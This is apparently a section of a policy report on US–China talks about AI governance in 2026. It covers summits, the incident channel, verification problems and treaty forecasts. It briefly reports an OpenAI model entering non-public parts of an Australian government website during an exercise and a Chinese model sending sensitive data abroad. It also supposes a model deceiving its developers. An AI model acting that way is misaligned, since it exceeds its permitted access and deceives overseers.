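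Governments have two obvious opportunities to start negotiating binding rules in 2027, at the UN Dialogue in New York and at the G20. Whether a Manchester Compact started that negotiation or was just another declaration would depend on whether it committed them to write the rules by a certain date, not on how detailed it was.

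## The talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not published any agreement that limits the AI systems either country can build. American officials have described further agreements, on "guardrails" and on military uses, that do not appear in China's published accounts.

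### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former American official Ryan Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

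Biden and Xi made more progress themselves when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. This required little of either country, because the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022 and there was no public sign that China planned to let a machine make the decision. Neither country could check whether the other was complying.

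### Three meetings in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The leaders announced that official talks on AI would resume but signed nothing on the subject (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) described the result as a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

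The September meeting produced the clearest result. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on the subject and does not mention the proposal. But after Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

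The American and Chinese texts are almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. They differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and "in November 2026" in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

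The two accounts differ much more about Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but gave no details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. It reports only that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

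| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Guardrails, and a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups | A more pragmatic framework for dialogue (Fudan University) | No signed agreement on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same | Matching statements from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | Guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | Xi urged coordination on safety and human control | Xi's remarks, in the Chinese account |

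Bessent described the military agreement in several ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the decision to start a campaign. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement.

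An oral understanding between leaders can still influence what their armed forces do. But American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week, so their government seems unlikely to have understood the agreement in its broadest sense. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it and its meaning was clear.

### Whether the dialogue has met

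China's Commerce Ministry counts the New York talks of 20 September as the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session due in November would be the second. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date as of 17 November. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for November.

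Neither government appears to have announced a session by 5 December. They could say that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange, though Caixin did not treat it as one. Officials may also have met privately. Even if the two sides missed the date, the talks would not be a stalled negotiation by the definition used here, because neither side had a mandate to conclude an agreement.

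The preparations look uncomfortably like those for the Geneva talks in 2024. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. Hass, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, says that those talks progress in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing, so one late session is weak evidence about the dialogue's future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

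The dialogue also depends on trade relations. The Commerce Ministry places it within the two countries' trade consultations, and Bessent and He Lifeng lead both. This gives the AI talks senior attention and a regular occasion to meet, but a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt them. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

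### What the United States wants

American officials want to reduce the risks of AI without giving up their lead. Bessent has said the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). Trump has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that China would catch up.

But a lead does not protect the United States from every danger. Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download. Bessent says in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) that these are 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American models and lack guardrails. A terrorist or criminal could use one however far ahead American companies were. Chinese cooperation could reduce this risk, and the United States can't easily get the same result alone. It can strengthen its own defences, as Bessent also recommends, but that helps only against attacks that defenders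 can anticipate.

Domestic politics gives the administration reasons both to pursue talks on AI and to favor other subjects. Calls for stricter AI rules had been growing for weeks before the September summit, and a dialogue with China lets President Trump respond to them without restricting American companies. The Republican losses in the midterm elections also gave him reason to seek a visible success abroad, but George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that one would be easier to achieve in farm trade than in AI or chips.

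Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This doesn't rule out a deal with China. The administration dislikes global governance in large part because it would give many other countries a say over American companies, which an agreement between two governments would not do.

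### What China wants

China may want better relations mainly to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that economic problems at home have made Beijing eager to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Talks on AI help keep relations calm while Chinese companies catch up and build their own supply of chips. The talks also present China as the equal of the United States in a field where China is behind.

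The Chinese government has its own fears about AI. Brown reports that its spy chief warned in September that opponents could use the technology for "cognitive" warfare against the state. Bessent cites an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and he thinks it made officials in Beijing take the risks more seriously. This is an American official's guess about Chinese thinking, but R. David Edelman, who takes part in the same unofficial talks as Hass, reports that Chinese participants worry about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons.

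These fears have not made China receptive to a slowdown. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed an AI industry proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. A freeze on capabilities would keep the country that is behind from ever catching up. Pakistan objects to a ban on new fissile material for the same reason.

### Chips and the limits of a deal

Neither government has shown much interest in the obvious trade of American chips for Chinese restraint. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the September talks on AI. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

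China has bought few of the chips that the United States allows it to buy. The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip. By July, very few had arrived, according to an American official. Stan reports that Chinese customs was blocking them, while Bessent attributes the lack of orders to China's effort to build its own chips. Either way, offering more H200s would probably not win many concessions from China. Offering more advanced chips might, but they would speed up China's AI development, which the United States is trying to stay ahead of.

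Each side can therefore do without a broad agreement. The United States has its lead and its export controls, and China has its own chip industry and competitive models. Each would lose more from an accident that the other mistook for an attack, or from a terrorist attack aided by a capable model, than from the lack of a broad agreement. Cooperation against these dangers need not change who is ahead. A bargaining range probably exists for warnings and for precautions against misuse, but it is probably narrow or empty for limits on capabilities.

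### From hotlines to limits on training

Officials and researchers are discussing different measures. Both governments have endorsed the incident channel in writing. American officials have also spoken of a best-practice protocol, checks before release and human control of military decisions. Researchers are discussing shared tests and limits on training, which would go further.

| Measure | Who is discussing it | What each side would need to verify |
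|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | Both governments | That the other side answers |
| Duty to report serious incidents | American officials, researchers | That the other side isn't hiding any |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | American officials | How well companies protect unpublished models |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | American officials | That a person really made the decision |
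| Testing before release | American officials for checks, researchers for shared tests | That the tested model is the one in use |
| Limits on training | Researchers | How many chips are running, where, and for what |

A hotline needs almost no verification, since either side can send a test message and see whether anyone replies. Agreeing on what to send over it is harder. The public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what the recipient should do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

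OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have wanted to know quickly that no one had ordered the intrusion. But a rule requiring notice of every such case might produce so many alerts that nobody would read them.

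A government also has to want to report. Suppose that admitting an incident costs it c in embarrassment and lost secrets. Let p be the chance that the other side would otherwise discover the incident and take it for an attack, and L the damage if it did. Reporting is worthwhile when

pL > c.

If c is 2 and L is 50, the government should report whenever p is above 4 percent. It should clearly report an AI agent that breaks into a foreign power grid, but not a model that deceives its developers inside a closed laboratory, because the other country would probably never find out. A voluntary channel would therefore help with incidents that cross borders but might miss early signs that developers were losing control, unless the two sides also had some way to look for unreported cases.

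Shared testing could begin with little access, because American experts can already download and test the published Chinese models. The most advanced American models cannot be downloaded, so Chinese testers would need American companies to give them access. Both sides would also have to confirm that a company had not changed its model after the test. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, which might include methods for detecting dangerous behaviour. Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

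Misuse by outsiders is easier to monitor in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model. But checking that thieves cannot copy an unpublished model would mean inspecting a rival's security, and the inspection could reveal how to get past it.

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions may be the hardest to verify. The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, and changing the software could take minutes. Even complete records of past operations would not prove how the drone would be set up in a war. The promise could still be useful if each government wanted to avoid machine errors for its own reasons, but neither could safely rely on the other's word in a crisis.

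Limits on training would need the most intrusive checks. Inspectors would have to count chips in both countries and in the foreign data centres that companies rent, then find out what those chips were doing without copying the models on them. Nobody in either government appears to have proposed this publicly. A training limit would also affect the AI race between the two countries, which both governments have so far kept out of the talks.

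## A forecast for the AI talks

There is about a 45 percent chance that the United States and China will agree on a written text with at least one specific safety commitment by the end of 2028. A binding treaty that limits or monitors advanced AI is much less likely by the end of 2030. The chance is about 6 percent for a treaty that both countries join and 5 percent for a treaty without at least one of them. These are this report's own estimates, and they rest on judgments that others could reasonably make differently.

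### Rival verdicts on the talks

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its latest report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. One of its 12 main conclusions is that AI governance is fragmented and increasingly framed as a matter of national security, "with little international consensus among states on its direction" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

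The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026), citing Japan's *Yomiuri*, gave a harsher account, in which the panel found that the talks on AI safety had made no progress. It reported three reasons: the summit declarations have no legal force, the United States and China treat AI as a contest they must win, and discussion has moved from safety to economic benefits.

That description is fair to the search for binding rules but too harsh on everything else, because governments have set up testing institutes, a UN scientific panel and a channel for AI incidents since 2023. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel also warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days after publication but issued no joint text on AI that would change the verdict.

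Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House had reached a similar conclusion in March. Their paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), calls binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible". They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Many other governments care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it.

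Domestic limits can make a government want a treaty, as they did with CFCs, so the point about American incentives is weaker than it looks.

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt one on reactor safety until 1994. The financial crisis led to the Basel III standards for banks, which are not a treaty. WannaCry mainly strengthened national authorities. An AI crisis might therefore lead fairly quickly to a duty to warn other countries, but limits on AI might come much later or not at all.

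Chatham House also suggests drafting treaties before a crisis and leaving questions such as enforcement until governments approve the treaties. A ready draft would save time, but governments postponed the hardest part of the pandemic agreement in much the same way and still cannot sign the agreement.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, gave the most open-minded verdict in the title of its article *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which continues "Don't count them out either". The article appeared on 14 September, when worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Both halves of the title held up, since eleven days later the two governments had agreed on an incident channel but on nothing that would slow development. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) also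 found more progress than expected, because the talks had become a formal mechanism.

These verdicts conflict less than their tone suggests. AI100 and Chatham House mainly judge rules that would bind many governments, while the Atlantic Council wrote about what two leaders might do, so the two sets of talks need separate forecasts.

### How the talks score

The table applies the four features recorded for the 25 stalled negotiations to the AI talks as they stand in December 2026.

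| Feature | Multilateral talks | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete draft | No | No |
| Few blocking states | Yes, though one is the United States | Yes, but either can block |
| Majority able to outvote objectors | No | Impossible with two parties |
| Verification needed between rivals | Yes | Yes for limits, hardly at all for warnings |

Some of these scores are generous. The United States is the only major power that has openly rejected global rules on AI, but no government has had to respond to a draft treaty. China stayed out of the Seoul plan to define severe risks, and others might object once they saw a draft. In principle, a majority in the UN General Assembly could outvote the objectors. But most governments have put access to AI ahead of safety, so there is no sign of a majority for binding limits.

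Both sets of talks have few blocking states and a need for verification. Three of the 25 past cases had the same combination. The talks on atomic energy and on a nuclear test ban led to partial agreements, while those on fissile material have produced nothing.

The multilateral talks on AI most resemble the atomic energy talks. In both, scientists warned of catastrophe, one country was ahead, and its main rival had reason to fear rules that would keep it behind. The atomic talks were further along in one respect, because the atomic commission had a mandate and a detailed plan within six months of its creation.

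The United States and China could reach a partial agreement on AI, like the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests. They could leave out limits on training and agree on warnings, or on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. If either government insists on settling who may build what, the talks are more likely to stall, as the fissile material talks did.

### Allowing for talks that have not begun

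All 25 past cases had a formal mandate, which the AI talks lack. Treating the talks as a newly stalled negotiation gives a starting estimate of a 46 percent chance of some agreement within five years. That estimate must be multiplied by the chance that a negotiation begins.

Governments have discussed the safety of advanced AI at international meetings for three years, since Bletchley, without starting to negotiate binding rules. With the small-sample correction used earlier, the chance of a start in the coming year is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 percent. If nothing happens in 2027, the chance for 2028 falls to 1/6, or 17 percent. The chance of a start by the end of 2028 is therefore

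1 − (0.80 × 0.83) = 33 percent.

This brings the 46 percent down to about 15 percent, before any allowance for what the United States and China want.

A rough check gives the same answer. Governments held long preliminary discussions on competition policy, forests, autonomous weapons and climate change. Only the climate discussions led to negotiations on a binding text within five years. With the same correction, one success in four becomes 2/6, or 33 percent. These four cases are not a random sample, so the agreement between the two methods is partly luck.

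Nobody has tried to write a treaty, so the three years without one are weak evidence about whether an acceptable treaty is possible, and better evidence about whether the main powers want to look for one.

### A US–China text by the end of 2028

This forecast comes true if both governments publish a joint text, or matching statements, in which each accepts a new commitment on AI safety. The commitment must name the systems, decisions or incidents it covers. A promise to hold talks does not count, nor does the existing agreement to open an incident channel. A published list of incidents that each side must report would count, as would a statement like the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

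There are two reasonable starting points. Among the 25 stalled negotiations, 32 percent reached some agreement within two years. The two governments' own record is a closer match but a very short one. They have produced one qualifying text, in Lima, in the 3.1 years since they agreed to hold official talks. At that rate, the chance of another in the next 2.1 years is

1 − e^(−2.1/3.1) = 49 percent.

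The average of the two is about 40 percent.

Several things justify adding 10 points. American officials have already named measures they want, and most of the simpler ones need little verification. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and will soon meet again. The dangers are becoming harder for either side to dismiss. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that leading American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie thinks China is taking the risks more seriously, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. He cites a Chinese advisory committee's frank public assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models.

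The forecast is five points lower because China's published accounts have repeatedly left out what American officials described as agreed. Some experts also advise against seeking written commitments at this stage. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation. That may be the best way to build trust, but if officials follow this advice, the forecast will probably fail even if the talks go well.

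The result is 40 + 10 − 5 = 45 percent, with a plausible range of 25 to 65 percent. The standard for success is low, since the Lima statement required little of either country. A text that required either government to do something it was not already doing might be half as likely.

### A binding treaty by the end of 2030

A treaty counts if it is in force by the end of 2030 and requires its members to limit the development of advanced AI or submit it to monitoring. Bilateral treaties count, as do agreements that an American president joins without a Senate vote. The Council of Europe convention does not count, because it exempts most research on unreleased systems.

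The five cases that needed verification between rivals are the best match for a treaty with both countries. Two of them, the test ban and the European troop cuts, led to some agreement within five years of the stall. With the small-sample correction, that gives an estimated chance of 3/7, or 43 percent.

For a treaty that lacks the United States, China or both, the best guide is how often governments went ahead that way in the past. They did so within about two years in 6 of 30 cases, counting the five near misses. The six are the partial test ban, the Kyoto rules, the pandemic agreement, the arms trade treaty and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The corrected rate is 7/32, or 22 percent.

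| Step | Treaty with both | Treaty without at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 22% |
| A formal negotiation begins by the end of 2028 | × 0.33 = 14% | × 0.33 = 7.3% |
| Both countries take part | × 0.50 = 7.1% | – |
| The treaty is in force by the end of 2030 | × 0.60 = 4.3% | × 0.50 = 3.6% |
| Allowance for a severe AI incident | × 1.33 = 5.7% | × 1.33 = 4.9% |
| Estimate | 6% | 5% |
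| Plausible range | 2% to 15% | 1% to 12% |

The one-half chance that the United States and China both take part comes from the four AI summits. Both countries endorsed the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi, but only one endorsed each of the texts from Seoul and Paris. Those texts were voluntary, so the estimate is on the high side for a multilateral negotiation. It is too low for a bilateral negotiation between the two, which would include both by definition.

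The timing step covers both negotiation and ratification. Rivals can ratify quickly when they want to. The partial test ban took effect about two months after they signed it. But talks on that treaty had begun in 1958, and the talks on medium-range missiles took seven years. Talks that began in 2028 would have to move much faster. A treaty among other governments could be easier to write but slower to take effect. The landmine, arms trade and cluster munitions treaties took 17 to 26 months after adoption to enter into force.

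The allowance for an incident is mostly guesswork. It assumes a one-in-three chance by the end of 2028 of an AI incident severe enough to change what governments want, and that such an incident would double the chance of a treaty. On average, this multiplies the chance of a treaty by (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 2) = 1.33. People who agree with Wilkinson and colleagues would expect a larger effect, but the record of the seven crises considered earlier is a reason for caution.

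The ranges come from varying the inputs. A treaty with both countries has about a 1 percent chance if the chance of a start is 20 percent, the chance that both take part is 30 percent, the timing factor is 0.4, and no incident helps. The result rises to 18 percent if those three figures are 50 percent, 60 percent and 0.7, the base rate is 57 percent, and the factor for incidents is 1.5. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the range in the table is a little narrower.

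A treaty without one of the main powers is no more likely than a treaty with both, even though it needs fewer signatures. Few governments would see much point in it, because a treaty among countries that don't build advanced models would restrict almost nobody.

### Comparison with Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, has two similar questions. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether such a treaty will "be signed by the US and China before the following years". Signing a treaty is easier than becoming party to it, because a country that signs may never ratify.

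| Wording | Date of the forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be party to" | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| "Be party to" | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| "Be party to" | August and October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| "Be signed by" | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| "Be signed by" | August and October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The latest figures in the table are from Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures*. They predate all three of the leaders' meetings in 2026, so forecasters may have changed their minds since. Only 22 people had answered the question about becoming parties, and only 26 had answered the one about signing.

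The forecast most comparable to the 6 percent estimate is the 16 percent for both countries being parties. Metaculus settled the 2025 part of that question on 1 January 2025, so its 2030 date is presumably 1 January 2030. The forecasters in autumn 2025 were therefore looking about four years ahead, which is roughly the time now left until the end of 2030.

The wording may explain part of the gap. A treaty that "monitors AI development" could be one in which governments only report on their national policies, which would not count here. The forecasters may also have given less weight to the lack of a mandate. Giving the small crowd's forecast a quarter of the weight would raise the estimate from 6 to about 8 percent.

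The two questions do support the assumed factor of 0.6 for timing. Dividing 16 by 26 implies about a 62 percent chance that a treaty the countries had signed would also bind them by the deadline. The match is loose, because the factor also covers the time needed to negotiate.

The higher figure for signing looks hard to defend when compared with another forecast. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. Governments had discussed those weapons for 12 years and had a draft. A president might reject a weapons ban and still sign a treaty on AI development, but it would be surprising if the AI treaty, which has no draft, were five times as likely to be signed.

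### What could break the comparison

AI is changing faster than anything in the 25 past cases. At the rate the UN panel estimated, AI agents would be able to handle software tasks 11 to 64 times as long by the end of a two-year negotiation as at the start. Limits that negotiators defined at the start could be meaningless by the signing. Negotiators could instead agree on a body with the power to revise the limits, as governments did when they repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty, but the United States and China would then have to accept rules they had not yet seen.

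Fast progress in AI could also help. Governments that see AI do something alarming every few months may change their positions faster than they did on nuclear weapons. AI could make the missing verification tools easier to design. It is hard to say whether speed helps more than it hurts, so it is a reason to widen the forecast's ranges, not to raise or lower the estimate.

Another difference is that private companies own the most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the missiles they agreed to scrap. An American president could not carry out a treaty limiting AI without power over those companies, and getting that power would probably require a new law. Companies also know more than governments about what their models can do. Tanner and colleagues report that in June the G7 countries invited AI executives to join their leaders at the summit in Évian.

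The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that one AI company has called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist has also written about coordinating to slow development if necessary. Neither company has formally paused development. The think tank adds that important groups may not engage with the idea of coordination until the American or Chinese government treats it as at least a possibility.

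Like DuPont before the ozone treaty, an AI company that expects limits may want its competitors to face them too. But DuPont had substitutes to sell at a higher price, while an AI company that slowed down would have nothing to sell in place of the more capable model it had not built.

Finally, a treaty could arrive too late. The chance of a treaty that includes both countries is 6 percent by the end of 2030 but less than 1 percent by the end of 2028, because negotiations have not begun. For anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within two years, the chance of a timely treaty is therefore close to zero. The US–China text could come sooner, but the versions most likely to succeed would help governments respond to an accident and do little to prevent one.

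### Signs to watch

The table lists events that should change the estimates. Each figure assumes that nothing else has changed since December 2026.

| Date | Event | Better news | Worse news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Miami | Both governments name a safety measure they will negotiate: US–China text rises to 55% | Neither account mentions AI safety: falls to 43% |
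| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce expires | Extension: US–China text rises to 47% | New tariffs: falls to 30% |
| End of March 2027 | Six months after the agreement to hold an AI dialogue | A confirmed session since September: US–China text rises to 50% | No confirmed session: falls to 35% |
| May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue in New York | Both countries accept a mandate for binding rules: treaty with both rises to 34% | Another summary: falls to 5% |
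| During 2027 | Britain's G20 presidency | Both countries agree to write binding rules by a set date: treaty with both rises to 34% | Declaration only: falls to 5% |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | The winner wants an AI treaty with China: treaty with both rises by half | The winner opposes one: falls by a third |
| End of 2028 | Two years without a mandate | – | Both treaty estimates fall to about 1% |

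The 34 percent figure comes from the earlier calculation. Once both countries have started negotiating, we can remove the steps for whether talks begin and whether both countries take part, which leaves 43% × 0.60 × 1.33.

Good news from the UN and the G20 moves the estimates much more than bad news because most people already expect bad news. Suppose the session in New York has a 3 percent chance of producing a mandate that both countries accept, and that such a mandate would raise the estimate to 34 percent. Today's estimate of 5.7 percent then implies an estimate of about 4.8 percent after an ordinary session, since (0.03 × 34) + (0.97 × 4.8) = 5.7. Another vague declaration would therefore lower the estimate by only about 0.9 percentage points, which is no reason to give up on a treaty that was already unlikely.

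A group of governments could also call its own conference with its own voting rules, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a conference should raise the estimated chance of a treaty without one of the main powers from 5 to about 30 percent. The estimate is not higher, even though the earlier conferences all succeeded, because people remember successful conferences better than failed ones.

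Some of the most important signs could come at any time. A severe AI incident should raise the estimate for a treaty that includes both the United States and China from 6 to about 9 percent, provided that it makes the lack of an agreement worse for both governments. An incident that each blamed on the other could lower it. An American law limiting the development of advanced AI would probably matter as much, because it would give American companies a reason to want the same limits on their Chinese competitors.
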